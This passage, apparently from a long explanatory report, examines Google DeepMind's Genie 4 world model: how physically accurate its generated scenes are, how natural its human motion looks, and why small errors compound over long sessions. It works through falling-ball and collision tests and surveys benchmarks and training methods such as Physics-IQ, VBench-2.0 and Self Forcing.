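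Popular AI points out that the launch examples come with no reproducible benchmark comparing the model's predictions with measured trajectories. In January, Google listed imperfect physics among Project Genie's known problems. DeepMind's list of Genie 4's limitations does not mention physics as such, and the closest item is the difficulty of modelling complex interactions between users, other agents and their surroundings. The omission is only weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

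### A falling ball

An event is physically plausible if it looks right to a viewer, and physically accurate if it matches the measured outcome of the same event. A ball's fall, for example, can look right and still be far from accurate.

Suppose a steel ball drops from a height h of 2 metres. Air resistance hardly matters over such a short fall, so the time it takes is

t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 2 / 9.81) ≈ 0.64 seconds

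where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s² on Earth. At 24 frames per second, the fall should last about 15 frames. Weaker gravity would stretch it out:

| Gravity | g (m/s²) | Fall time from 2 m | Frames at 24 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 9.81 | 0.64 s | 15 |
| Mars | 3.7 | 1.04 s | 25 |
| Moon | 1.6 | 1.58 s | 38 |

Most viewers would probably find it plausible if a generated ball took 18 frames to fall. But 18 frames is 0.75 seconds, which corresponds to a g of 7.1 m/s² (2h/t²), more than a quarter too low.

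Anyone with access to Genie 4 could run this test, but it would be hard to measure g accurately. Miscounting the 2-metre fall by one frame changes the estimate by about 13%. A 20-metre fall lasts about 48 frames, so the same mistake changes the estimate by about 4%. A generated scene also has no known scale, so the tester would have to guess the height from something like a door, which the model might have made unusually large.

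Dropping two balls from different heights avoids the problem of scale:

t₁² / t₂² = h₁ / h₂

The ratio of two fall times doesn't depend on the strength of gravity. A ball that falls 2 metres should take 1.41 times as long as one that falls 1 metre, on Earth or the Moon, even if the whole clip is in slow motion. The tester only needs the ratio of the heights, which they can measure on the screen if both balls are equally far from the camera.

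Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, ran both kinds of test on video generators. In most models, objects fell about as slowly as they would on the Moon or Mars. Assuming the wrong frame rate could have explained this, but rescaling the time did not remove the errors. Most models also failed the two-ball test. In one example, the higher ball covered much less distance than the lower one in the same time, which can't happen under any constant gravity. The tests did not include Genie 4, which came out almost a year later and so may well do better.

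### How a model can learn physics from video

No one needs to give a video model the equation for gravity. For a ball in free fall, the height in the next frame follows from the two frames before it:

next height = 2 × current height − previous height − g × Δt²

Δt is the time between frames. At 24 frames per second, the last term is about 1.7 centimetres, so the ball falls that much further in each frame than in the one before. During training, a model that captures this pattern predicts videos of falling balls better than one that doesn't.

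*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains how Genie-type models learn such patterns. A predictive model F learns to produce each latent frame z from the previous one and an action a:

zₜ₊₁ = F(zₜ, aₜ)

Engineers fit F to video, and no law of mechanics restricts what it can generate, even though the formula looks like an equation of motion.

A model can also predict its training videos well without learning a general rule. If it has seen thousands of balls fall from tables, it can continue a new clip by imitating the most similar ones. Imitation and a real rule give nearly the same results on familiar cases, but differ when the model is tested on a speed, size or combination of objects that was missing from the training data.

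In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?*, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained video models from scratch on simulated 2D scenes, in which simple shapes moved at constant speed, collided or flew in an arc. Because a simulator produced the videos, the researchers knew the exact rules of motion and could choose which cases to leave out of the training data. They measured how far the speeds in the generated videos deviated from the correct ones.

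The models were very accurate when the test cases were within the range of speeds and sizes used in training, and more data and larger models improved accuracy further. Outside that range, the errors were far larger, and scaling up hardly reduced them. For new combinations of familiar objects, accuracy was in between. As the number of scene types in the training data rose from 6 to 60, the share of visibly abnormal videos dropped from 67% to 10%.

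The failures suggest that the models were imitating similar cases from their training. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model turned a blue ball into a square. When the models matched a new case to old ones, they relied most on colour, then on size, then speed, and least on shape, although colour is the only one of these that should not affect how a ball moves.

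But Kang's models were small and trained only on simple shapes. Later work gives a more mixed picture. Thozhiyoor and colleagues fine-tuned a video generator on just 100 clips of a single falling ball, which raised its effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s², still about a third too weak. The improvement carried over to two-ball drops and to objects on slopes, neither of which appeared in the clips. Copying the nearest fine-tuning clip would not easily explain this, although the generator's original training presumably included slopes.

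*Apple-π* (July 2026), a benchmark that tests gravity, momentum and Newton's first law separately and then in combination, found that current video models generally do worse on the combined cases. If a ball rolls off a table and hits another ball on the floor, its speed at the end of the fall has to be its speed at the start of the collision, and the models are poor at carrying such quantities over. They also did worse on real-world scenes than on simulated ones. "Unified" models, which have stronger components for visual understanding, scored higher overall but showed the same drop.

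### Comparing generated videos with filmed events

*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) introduced Physics-IQ, a benchmark that compares generated videos with film of real events. It covers 66 events, in areas from solid mechanics to magnetism, each filmed with three cameras. A model receives either the first three seconds or a single still frame and generates the next five seconds. The score reflects where and when motion occurs, and how much.

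Real events never repeat exactly, so the researchers filmed each one twice. A score of 100% means the generated video resembles the real one as closely as the second take does. The best model in the original study scored just under 30%. OpenAI's Sora came last, with 10%, even though its videos were the hardest for an AI judge to tell from real footage. This is probably the clearest evidence that making a video look real and getting its physics right are separate abilities.

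Scores then rose quickly. In April 2025, Sand AI reported 56% for MAGI-1, a model that generates video in successive chunks. In *Inference-time Physics Alignment of Video Generative Models with Latent World Models* (2026), Yuan and colleagues reported 62.6%, which won a competition in late 2025. Their system generated several candidate videos and used a second model to favour the physically likely ones. Generating several candidates would be difficult in a live session, where Genie 4 has about 42 milliseconds per frame. These results are about a year old, so newer models may have scored higher.

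MAGI-1's 56% also came from tests in which it was given the first three seconds of video. With only a still image, it scored about 30%. Some of that drop reflects missing information, since a photograph of a ball in mid-air doesn't show whether the ball is rising or falling. Genie 4 starts from text or a single image, so the still-image version of Physics-IQ would suit it best. A tester could upload the image, describe the scene, leave the controls alone and record five seconds.

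However, Physics-IQ compares regions of the picture and does not calculate forces or momentum. It also tests only what happens when nobody intervenes, although interactive models are meant mainly to respond to a user's actions. The 2026 revisit benchmarks include interactive models, but they mostly measure memory.

### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual test keeps the starting scene fixed, changes one action or property, and checks whether the outcome changes as it should. For example, let puck A slide across smooth ice at speed u and hit puck B, which is at rest. If the collision is head-on and loses no energy, the speeds afterwards are

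speed of A = u × (m_A − m_B) / (m_A + m_B)

speed of B = u × 2m_A / (m_A + m_B)

where m_A and m_B are the masses. The tester can then compare four versions of the scene:

| Version | A after the collision | B after the collision |
|---|---|---|
| Both pucks 1 kg, A arrives at 3 m/s | Stops | 3 m/s |
| A arrives at 6 m/s | Stops | 6 m/s |
| B weighs 2 kg | Bounces back at 1 m/s | 2 m/s |
| B is blue instead of red | Stops | 3 m/s |

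Real pucks lose some energy when they collide, so the exact speeds would differ. But total momentum, the sum of each puck's mass times its velocity, should be the same just before and just after impact. In the third version, it is 3 kg·m/s before and 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 kg·m/s after. The blue puck is a control. If its colour changes the result, the model is probably matching the scene to similar videos, as Kang's models did.

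Two runs could differ by chance even if the tester changed nothing, so one run of each version would not be enough. With 20 runs of each, the tester could check whether runs of different versions differ more than runs of the same version do. At Google's developer prices, 80 ten-second runs would cost about $80.

雷峰网 proposes a similar test for a simulated robot arm that transfers liquid with a pipette. The arm starts from the same position in two runs, but aims correctly in one and clearly misses the target in the other. If both runs succeed, an AI agent that practises in this world can't learn that aim matters.

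雷峰网 also warns that the prompt may determine the result. If the prompt describes a successful transfer, the model may generate one no matter how badly the arm is aligned. One of DeepMind's own prompts has a robot arm dispense liquid into a lab plate, "triggering tiny electric sparks". Pipetting doesn't normally cause sparks, so any sparks in the clip come from the prompt. A fair test would therefore use a prompt that describes the setup but not the outcome.

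A checker that measures the outcome using only the generated scene can repeat the scene's mistakes, so 雷峰网 suggests using independent evidence where possible, such as a rule checker for a board game or a separate dynamics model for a robot arm. For the pucks, ordinary motion-tracking software and the momentum equation would be enough.

According to NeurIPS's abstract on Genie 3, its text-driven events let users "model counterfactuals". Users can ask what would happen if it started to rain, and these tests would establish whether the answer is correct.

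### Can scale and video produce reliable physics?

Google DeepMind has argued that the ability to simulate physics emerges in models trained on enough video. In 2024, it listed physics among the abilities that had emerged in Genie 2 "at scale", along with object interactions and character animation. In 2025, it credited its video generators Veo 2 and Veo 3 with "a deep understanding of intuitive physics". *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (2025), a DeepMind paper, supports this claim with tasks that Veo 3 was not specifically trained to do, including examples of buoyancy and air resistance.

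Learned physics would also be very useful in practice if it were accurate enough. Semafor's *DeepMind’s new AI Genie 3 could change physics modeling* (2025) singled out the water in Genie 3's videos, where ocean waves crash against a barrier and throw up spray. Calculating spray from the equations of fluid motion takes a great deal of computing power, but a model like Genie 3 can generate a frame of spray with about as much computing power as it needs for a frame of an empty room.

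The argument against Genie 4's accuracy is that nothing forces the model to obey the physical laws it has learned. *World Models* (2026), a June survey, concludes that video models capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws as hard constraints. A game engine, by contrast, can calculate a collision so that momentum is conserved. A video model also has to infer properties that the picture doesn't show, since a hollow ball and a solid one can look identical.

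Strict physical constraints would also conflict with what many users want. 虎嗅网 describes a test video in which a user types that a mouse in a suit grows wings, and the mouse takes off and lands on a coffee cup. A model that couldn't generate anything physically impossible would be much less fun to use. DeepMind has to train one model to handle both the mouse and the robot arm.

Google's *Ask a Techspert*, an interview about Project Genie that predates Genie 4, describes the approach fairly. Jack Parker-Holder, a DeepMind researcher, explains that a ball on the floor starts rolling if the user bumps into it. When the model does a good job, he says, "it looks realistic". The published clips support his claim that the physics looks plausible.

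The evidence for accuracy is weaker, but it doesn't suggest a fixed limit. Physics-IQ scores doubled within about a year, and 100 clips were enough to correct much of one model's error in simulating gravity. But large errors remained in both cases, and *Apple-π* found that chains of events are still difficult. The survey leaves open whether models can learn physics from video alone, or whether they also need to intervene in the world or have physical rules built in. For now, it seems reasonable to expect Genie 4 to make a dropped ball fall and bounce convincingly, but not to rely on the timing without measuring it.

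### Which uses need accuracy?

Many of the uses that Google has in mind need only plausibility. According to 虎嗅网, some early testers use Genie 4 to plan film scenes, trying out camera angles, lighting and dialogue before the shoot. A director can choose a camera angle even if a falling vase takes three frames too long. Other uses depend on the numbers:

| Use | What has to be right | Standard |
|---|---|---|
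| Planning a film scene | The look of the shot | Plausibility |
| Games and casual exploration | Events that make sense to the player | Plausibility |
| Teaching an agent to find its way | Which routes are open or blocked | Mostly plausibility |
| A physics lesson | Times, distances and speeds | Accuracy |
| Training a robot to handle objects | Weight, friction and contact | Accuracy |
| Predicting flood damage | Water depth and force | Accuracy |

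heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports that the Genie team is thinking mainly of robotics and of simulating disasters. How accurate a disaster simulation must be depends on its use. If a flood is simulated for an evacuation drill, the water only has to rise convincingly and block the right exits. But an engineer who needs to know whether a wall will hold needs a simulation with the correct water depth and speed.

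Robots are the most demanding case because mistakes they learn in simulation carry over into the real world. In a simulation with the Moon's gravity, a ball dropped from 2 metres takes 1.58 seconds to land. A robot that learned there to catch the ball just before it landed would close its hand almost a second too late on Earth.

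## How natural is the human motion?

People in Genie 4's published clips move plausibly, at least in short shots. Nobody appears to have independently tested how often their movement goes wrong, or how long each person stays recognizable as the same person. Other recent video generators do well on automatic checks of bodies and faces, but those checks would miss some of the most likely failures in a crowd.

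### What DeepMind claims and shows

Google DeepMind advertised "natural human motion" in its launch post, and its public page says that generated characters "move – and behave – naturally". According to Gangwar, Google also claims that people respond organically to their environment. A Chinese launch report, 智东西's *空气动力学、碰撞都能模拟* (2026), says that people move more naturally than in Genie 3 given the same prompt, but provides no measurements.

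The hardest test of these claims is a clip of a rural Japanese railway station in the 1980s. In its prompt, Google DeepMind asked for a dense crowd "standing, walking, boarding and waiting with luggage", a single inspector in a navy uniform close to the camera, and a long red train on the nearest track. A crowd is much harder to generate than one person because passengers have to avoid each other and keep blocking each other from view. DeepMind lists interactions between several independent agents as an open research problem.

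However, most of the prompt is about composition. It repeatedly specifies that the train must be close and the platform full, but apart from boarding, it includes nothing for the passengers to respond to, such as a dropped suitcase or a late train. The clip is therefore better evidence of how people move than of how they behave.

Several other prompts call for less movement. A saxophonist sways on the spot, a magician stands beside a table, and the faces of the couple on the motorcycle fill the foreground, so their legs hardly matter. A backstage theatre scene is harder because a man walks through narrow corridors while performers hurry towards the stage. The prompt for an illustrated street says any people "must not all look identical", perhaps because its writer had seen crowds of near-copies.

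Genie 3 had visible problems with walking. *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations* reported that the model sometimes produced people who appeared to walk backwards. TechTalks mentioned the same fault two days later, possibly from the same source. In *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, the tester's characters walked through walls or other solid objects several times. None of these reports includes how often the faults occurred, so there is no baseline for measuring Genie 4's improvement.

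### One step on the platform

A watermelon on a plinth is a single solid object until it bursts. A walking person has dozens of joints, and their movements have to fit together. Take a commuter who walks at 1.4 metres per second with steps of 0.7 metres. Each step lasts half a second, or 12 frames at 24 frames per second, and several things must agree across those frames:

- **Limb lengths.** The thigh and shin stay the same length, although each looks shorter in the picture when it points towards the camera.
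- **The planted foot.** One foot stays on the same spot while the hips move forward by about 6 centimetres per frame. The other foot swings from 0.7 metres behind it to 0.7 metres in front, which is about 12 centimetres per frame.
- **The shift of weight.** The body moves sideways towards the planted foot and tips forward until the other foot catches it. If that foot lands late and the commuter doesn't stumble, they seem to weigh nothing.
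- **The direction of travel.** The body goes where the steps would carry it.

Animators call a failure of the planted foot "foot sliding". If the body moves at speed v_body, but the movement of the legs would carry it at v_legs, the planted foot slides during a step of length T by

slide = |v_body − v_legs| × T

Several familiar faults are versions of this one mismatch:

| What the viewer sees | v_body | v_legs | Slide per step |
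|---|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | 1.4 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 0 |
| Slight skating | 1.4 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 10 cm |
| Walking on the spot | 0 | 1.4 m/s | 70 cm |
| Gliding backwards while stepping forwards | −1.4 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 1.4 m |

A person can also seem to walk backwards without any sliding if the legs and body both move in reverse. Most single frames would look fine, since a photograph of someone in mid-step often fits either direction, but the frames would be in the wrong order. The order is hard to follow because the left and right legs look alike and one hides the other every time they cross.

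Hands are difficult partly because they are small. A commuter who is 100 pixels tall has hands about 11 pixels long and fingers about one pixel wide. Many video models compress each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one position in the latent frame, which would leave one or two positions for the whole hand. (Genie 4's compression is undisclosed.)

Human movement also depends on intentions, which no frame shows directly. Someone heading for a carriage door slows down and turns before reaching it, so the model has to generate several steps that all fit the same goal. Viewers are also much more likely to notice a knee bending the wrong way than a similar error in a fold of silk.

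### The commuter behind the pillar

Natural movement lasts a second or two, so a model can base it on the previous 24 to 48 frames. Keeping a person's identity stable for a minute may require information from 1,440 frames earlier, and responding sensibly to an event requires knowing what a person would do about it. A model could therefore be excellent at walking and still be poor at keeping identity stable or responding to events.

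Suppose a woman in a green coat walks behind a pillar on the platform, and two seconds later a man in a grey suit walks out on the other side. His limbs are the right length, his feet don't slide, and any single frame would pass for a photograph, but the woman has disappeared and a different person has taken her place.

Popular AI says of the railway clip that another plausible commuter is not enough if the original person has effectively gone. A director would have to reshoot the scene. A user who had just asked the woman for directions would be talking to a different person, and an AI agent learning to follow someone through a crowd would wrongly learn that people can turn into other people.

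This mistake is easy to make because the prompt describes a crowd, and a man in a grey suit fits that description as well as a woman in a green coat does. Only the earlier frames show that it should be the woman. The inspector is a less useful test, as is a mug described in the prompt, because the model could generate an inspector in navy from the prompt alone, though probably with a different face.

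The woman doesn't have to come out from behind the pillar on time, or at all, because she could stop to read a timetable or turn back. But if the user walks around the pillar, she should still be behind it or have left in a way that makes sense. This makes a person harder to check than the mug in the revisit test, which should stay where it was.

### How researchers measure people in video

Pose-tracking software estimates where the joints are in each frame, and a tester can use those positions to calculate limb lengths and foot sliding. The camera should stay still, or the tester has to subtract its movement first. Some 3D trackers fit a standard human body to the picture, which can hide errors such as a stretching shin because the standard body's limbs have fixed lengths.

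Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VBench-2.0*, introduced a benchmark that has become a common starting point. It covers 18 abilities, with about 70 prompts for most of them, and several concern people:

- **Anatomy.** Three detectors look for faults in bodies, hands and faces, such as extra limbs or the wrong number of fingers. The researchers trained them on about 150,000 real and generated images. If any detector finds a fault, the person counts as abnormal, and the score is the number of normal people divided by the total.
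- **Identity.** Face-recognition software compares the face in each later frame with the face in the first.
- **Clothes.** A video-language model, which answers questions about footage, has to confirm that there is only one person, that it is the same person throughout, and that their clothes stay the same.
- **Interaction.** One AI model describes what two people do together, and another checks whether this matches the prompt, for example a handshake.
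- **Motion rationality.** A video-language model checks whether actions have their proper effects. Faults include "fake walking", in which the legs move but the person makes no progress, and eating that leaves the food whole.

| Model | Clip length | Anatomy | Identity | Clothes | Interaction | Motion rationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 5.3 s | 88.6% | 75.7% | 83.0% | 67.7% | 34.5% |
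| CogVideoX-1.5 | 10.1 s | 59.7% | 69.5% | 87.2% | 73.0% | 33.9% |
| Sora (480p) | 5.0 s | 86.5% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 59.0% | 34.5% |
| Kling 1.6 | 10.0 s | 87.0% | 72.0% | 91.8% | 72.7% | 38.5% |

The columns use different scoring rules, so their scores can't be compared with each other. In the identity column, the two models with five-second clips did better than the two with ten-second clips. Four models are too few to prove that length was the reason, but a longer clip gives a face more time to change.

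Zheng and colleagues also compared the automatic scores with human preferences. Annotators watched two videos generated from the same prompt and chose the better one on a given criterion. A model's win ratio is the share of comparisons it wins, with a tie counting as half a win. For anatomy, the human and automatic win ratios had a correlation of 95%.

That figure makes the anatomy check look more reliable than it is. It covers only four models, and it is high mainly because CogVideoX-1.5 came far behind the others on both measures. The automatic check put HunyuanVideo first, but the annotators put it third, behind Sora and Kling. By rank order alone, the correlation falls to 0.4. One possible reason is that the detectors' generated training videos came from HunyuanVideo and the CogVideo family, so the detectors may work differently on other models.

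### Where the field is now

Newer generators score much higher. *SynthForensics* (February 2026), a benchmark for detecting deepfakes of people, applied the same three checks of anatomy, identity and clothes to its own collection of generated videos. Identity and clothes scores were near-perfect across the generators. Anatomy scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, with daVinci-MagiHuman, a model that specialises in people, scoring lowest. The two sets of scores are only roughly comparable because the videos differ from those in the 2025 test, but the improvement is probably real.

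Even with these scores, a crowd would have visible faults. If 50 passengers are in view and the detectors find faults in 4% of them, two people look wrong in a typical frame, or seven if the rate is 14%. The real number could be higher, because people in a crowd are smaller and partly hidden.

A near-perfect identity score is also weak evidence against a switch like the commuter's. The VBench-2.0 identity check uses only stretches of video with exactly one person in them. It could catch the switch on an otherwise empty platform, where it would compare the man's face with the woman's, but it doesn't apply on a crowded one. VBench-2.0 also counts objects from frame to frame, but that test would miss the switch too, because one person went behind the pillar and one came out.

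Keeping a person's identity consistent after the camera moves away also seems far from solved, judging by its decline over repeated turns in Zhou and colleagues' tests. A test for crowds would have to track each person separately and compare their face, clothes and build every time they reappear. It would also need to score people seen from behind, when face recognition doesn't work.

### What would test Genie 4's people?

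Although subscribers have had access since November, the evidence about Genie 4's people still consists of clips DeepMind chose and viewers' comments on them, such as the one about the motorcyclist's helmet. The clips suggest that Genie 4 can make a crowd move plausibly for a short time. But DeepMind shortened them, and the cuts could easily have removed errors, such as a person walking behind a pillar and a different person coming out.

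Walking would be the easiest motion to test. A tester could ask for a platform with square paving stones, keep the camera still, and check whether each planted foot stays on its stone. The tester could also measure any sliding as a fraction of a stone's width, without knowing the stone's actual size.

The claim that people respond to their environment needs a more careful test. As with the robot arm and its pipette, the prompt should leave out the outcome. A tester could type "a suitcase falls over" without mentioning the passengers, then compare several runs with several in which no suitcase falls, because people on a platform turn their heads anyway. VBench-2.0's interaction score can't settle this claim because its prompts name the interaction.

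Even then, the response might not come from Genie 4 alone. If Gemini's plan includes the passengers looking round, the test measures how well Gemini predicts human behaviour and how well Genie 4 follows directions.

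## Why do small errors grow during a long session?

Small errors grow because a frame-by-frame model uses each frame it generates as input for the next, and it usually learned from real frames that had no such errors. Researchers have found several ways to slow this, and some 2026 models run for minutes without the picture breaking down. But most of their tests measure picture quality, which can stay high even when the model has lost the earlier contents of the scene.

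DeepMind has not published how it limits drift in Genie 4. 虎嗅网 reports that the team calls Genie 4 a "hybrid world model", in which language models work with a diffusion generator, so research on other diffusion models is a reasonable guide.

### Real frames in training, generated frames in use

In the standard training method, called teacher forcing, the model receives real past frames and learns to generate the next one. A small error doesn't carry over, because the next prediction also starts from real frames. In use, the model has to continue from its own imperfect frames, which it wasn't trained to do. Engineers call this mismatch exposure bias.

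Suppose a session opens on the white wall of a cottage:

1. The model generates the wall very slightly too yellow.
2. That frame joins the context. In the training footage, a yellowish wall really was yellowish, perhaps because of evening light, and it stayed that way in the next frame. The model therefore keeps the tint and adds a small error of its own.
3. If the new error also leans towards yellow, the tint deepens. The model may start to tint the grass and sky to match.
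4. Eventually the picture is yellower than anything in the training footage. The model has no experience of such frames, so its errors get larger.

Shapes can change in the same way. If the corner of a square tower comes out blurred, the next frame may show it slightly rounded, and later frames can continue from the rounded shape. This might be what happened to the castle tower in Genie 4's launch footage, but only DeepMind could check.

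*LongForcing* (2026), a study from Alibaba and Tsinghua University, suggests that small errors often build up instead of partly cancelling out, as errors in random directions would. Across 20 videos from one model, the average values in the latent frames shifted in consistent directions as the videos went on. *Mitigating Compounding Error via Video Representation Regularization* (2026) reports that badly affected videos often end in random noise or overexposed frames.

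### How fast can errors grow?

A simple formula shows why some models settle down and others fall apart:

eₜ₊₁ = λeₜ + ε

Here eₜ is the error in frame t, and ε is the new error that the model adds with each frame. The multiplier λ is the share of the old error that carries over into the next frame. (It has nothing to do with the break rate λ in the earlier survival calculation.) If λ is below 1, the model partly corrects old errors. If λ is above 1, it amplifies them. Starting from zero error, the error after n frames is

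eₙ = ε × (λⁿ − 1) / (λ − 1)

or simply nε if λ is exactly 1. The table shows the results after one and two minutes at 24 frames per second. The last column assumes that each frame adds an error of 0.01 levels on the usual colour scale from 0 to 255.

| λ | After 1,440 frames | After 2,880 frames | Colour error after one and two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100ε | 100ε | 1 level, then still 1 |
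| 1 | 1,440ε | 2,880ε | 14 levels, then 29 |
| 1.001 | About 3,200ε | About 16,800ε | 32 levels, then 168 |

These numbers are not measurements of Genie 4. In a real model, λ would vary with the scene, and a colour error can't grow beyond the ends of the scale. A model that generates frames in groups would also go through the loop fewer times.

The formula shows that correcting old errors matters more than making slightly better frames. With λ at 1.001, halving ε would only postpone the model's 60-second error to about 84 seconds. Lowering λ to 0.99 instead would make the error after two minutes 168 times smaller.

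If λ is 0.99, the error also reaches 90% of its final level in under 10 seconds, so the second minute would look about as good as the first. But Google says Genie 4 is at its best in the first 45 to 90 seconds, which suggests that its problems don't level off within 10 seconds, although they may include forgetting as well as accumulated error.

### Adding noise to past frames

GameNGen, Google's Doom simulator, uses the simplest remedy. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, recorded an AI agent playing the game, then trained an image generator to produce each frame from the previous 64 frames and actions. They deliberately damaged the past frames during training:

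1. Convert the real past frames into latent frames.
2. Choose a random noise level, up to a maximum of 0.7, and add that much noise to them.
3. Tell the network how much noise they contain.
4. Train the network to generate the clean next frame.

The network can't rely on copying a damaged frame, so it learns to repair the frames it receives. This lowers λ in the formula.

Without the added noise, quality fell quickly after 10 to 20 frames, which is a second or less at GameNGen's 20 frames per second. With it, the game stayed playable for minutes. The researchers took three-second clips after 5 to 10 minutes of play and asked people to tell them from the real game. In 150 comparisons, people picked the real game 50% of the time, exactly what guessing would give. (The researchers themselves, who knew the model's weaknesses, could often tell within seconds.)

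This is strong evidence that the picture remained stable, but a three-second clip can't show whether an enemy killed a minute ago has come back. GameNGen's context covers only 3.2 seconds, and doubling it from 32 to 64 frames barely improved its predictions. The model can work with so little context partly because it was trained on the levels of a single game, so it can infer the player's location from the current view. The ammunition and health counters also help it predict whether the player has already cleared an area. Genie 4 generates new places from a prompt and has no fixed map to rely on.

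Shlomi Fruchter, who co-created GameNGen, later co-wrote DeepMind's Genie 3 announcement, so DeepMind knows the technique well, but it hasn't disclosed whether Genie 4 uses it.

### Giving frames different noise levels

*Diffusion Forcing* (Chen, Marti Monso and colleagues, 2024) gives each frame in a training clip its own random noise level. The levels in a four-frame clip might be 10%, 80%, 0% and 45%. The network learns to remove the noise from each frame using that frame and the ones before it, so it is trained on many mixtures of clean and noisy context.

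This lets the system label each frame the model generates as slightly noisy before using it as context. The model then treats the frame as somewhat unreliable.

The researchers trained small models on clips of up to 72 frames from Minecraft and 36 frames from DMLab, a set of 3D mazes. Both models ran for 2,000 frames, about 28 and 56 times the length of their training clips, without the picture breaking down. The same network trained with ordinary teacher forcing diverged quickly.

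The evidence for these long runs is sample videos rather than quality scores, and the Minecraft videos were only 128 by 128 pixels. The researchers also discarded the Minecraft players' actions to make the videos less predictable. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the pictures stay stable, but it can't show that a user could control the world or find the same place again. In some Minecraft runs, a block of dirt filled the whole screen until the player turned around. The researchers attribute this mainly to their training footage.

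### Training on the model's own frames

Random noise is only a stand-in for a model's real errors. A yellow tint, for example, can spread evenly over a whole wall. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self Forcing*, therefore made the model practise on frames it had generated itself:

1. Start with a model that can already generate video.
2. Have it generate a complete five-second clip, continuing from its own earlier frames as it would in use.
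3. Compare the generated clips with realistic video. Frame-by-frame comparison is impossible because the generated scene never existed, so the training compares the two kinds of video statistically. In the main version, a larger video model represents what realistic clips look like.
4. Adjust the model to make its complete clips more realistic, and repeat.

To limit the compute needed to generate whole clips during training, the researchers used only four denoising passes per frame and trained on just one of them. They also blocked learning signals from passing back into earlier frames. Training took about an hour and a half on 64 H100 processors.

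One experiment isolates error accumulation well. Models generated clips either three latent frames at a time or one at a time. Generating one at a time takes three times as many steps, so errors have more chances to build up. All three models used four passes and the same statistical comparison. The scores come from VBench, the predecessor of VBench-2.0.

| Context during training | Groups of three | One at a time | Change |
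|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 82.32 | 78.12 | −4.20 |
| Real frames with different noise levels | 82.76 | 80.56 | −2.20 |
| The model's own frames | 84.31 | 84.26 | −0.05 |

Adding noise roughly halved the loss, and training on the model's own frames almost eliminated it. The version that generated frames in groups ran at 17 frames per second on one H100, which is fast enough for live use.

However, these clips lasted about five seconds and followed text prompts, with no user controlling them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quality still declines in videos much longer than the training clips. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) points out that, because the learning signals are blocked, the model learns from each group of frames only through that group's own result. It therefore isn't trained to avoid a small flaw that would cause a large one later.

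The mismatch between training and use can't be the whole explanation either. According to *Trajectory Forcing* (2026), researchers have seen colour shifts and blur even in models trained without that mismatch.

### The strongest successors in 2026

Many newer methods use longer practice runs. *LongForcing* trains the model on 321 of its own frames at a time, after earlier stages that use 81 or 121. It also extends the teacher, a second model that represents realistic video, so that it can assess the whole run at once.

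In 60-second tests from *WorldRoamBench*, the method's model followed the user's controls in 87 of 99 cases (88%), compared with 80% for Genie 3 and 97% for Alibaba's Happy Oyster. The method's published score for visual quality, 57.9, is also slightly above Genie 3's 56.3, but the researchers multiply the visual scores by the control rate. Without that multiplication, their model scores 65.9 and Genie 3 scores 70.5. The same correction gives an aesthetic drift of 0.23 for their model and 0.15 for Genie 3, the lowest of the six models compared. So DeepMind's previous model was already good at limiting visual drift over one minute.

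The study also shows snapshots from runs of up to 24 hours but includes no scores for those runs, so the snapshots are weak evidence that a world stays usable for a day.

*Fréchet Forcing* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a teacher model is a poor fit for models that respond to actions, because a general video model can't predict what the user's controls should do and an earlier version of the world model drifts in the same way. The method replaces the teacher with statistics from real frames. It rewards long runs for looking realistic and staying consistent with their own scene, while separate training on real clips preserves the response to actions.

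A model trained on 253-frame clips went badly wrong in longer runs. Its exploration scenes darkened within 250 frames and then faded to black. After at most 36 GPU-hours of further training on 381-frame clips, the model remained stable for more than 4,000 frames, or about 2 minutes 47 seconds at 24 frames per second. It still followed recorded robot commands and camera movements.

For the robot scenes, the researchers played recorded episodes forwards and backwards so that they had correct pictures to compare with late frames. At frame 4,000, the new model scored above 21 decibels, against 8.9 for the original, which means its average squared pixel error was about 16 times smaller. This tests a return to earlier positions, but it's easier than leaving a room and coming back because much of the scene probably stays in view in footage of a robot arm at a table.

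Other systems reach similar or greater lengths without a user:

- *MovieRoll* (2026) reports the highest total scores among the methods it compared, on videos of up to 60 seconds.
- *Rolling Sink* (2026) extends a five-second model to five minutes without any further training. It changes which frames the model keeps in its context, and runs less than 1% slower than the original.

| Work | Length | User control | What the main scores measure |
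|---|---|---|---|
| *LongForcing* | 60 seconds | Yes | Response to controls, visual quality |
| Zhao and colleagues | Over 4,000 frames | Yes, from recorded actions | Match with replayed footage, realism |
| *MovieRoll* | Up to 60 seconds | No, text prompts | Quality, naturalness and motion |
| *Rolling Sink* | 5 minutes | No, text prompts | Video quality and its decline |

None of these main scores shows whether a room is the same after a minute out of view.

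Some methods for generating long videos would also be poorly suited to a live session. *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a method called Rolling Forcing can generate several minutes of video in real time. It works on several future frames together, which reduces drift. But Huang and colleagues had warned that earlier methods of this kind partly generate future frames before the user sees the current one. If the user turns left, the next few frames may already show a turn to the right.

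### Anchoring a scene to its first frames

Another remedy is to keep the first few frames in the context even after later frames have dropped out. Engineers call these frames anchors or sinks. They are useful because the model generated them before errors built up, and if the session began with an uploaded image, the first frame contains no generated errors. In the cottage example, an early frame would still show a white wall.

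*Disen-Forcing* (2026) examined how a video model uses such frames by measuring its attention heads, the parts of the network that select which frames to draw on, across 50 prompts. Most heads drew mainly on the current frame, but a few kept drawing on the initial ones. The paper suggests that these few use the early frames as a clean reference while the others handle motion.

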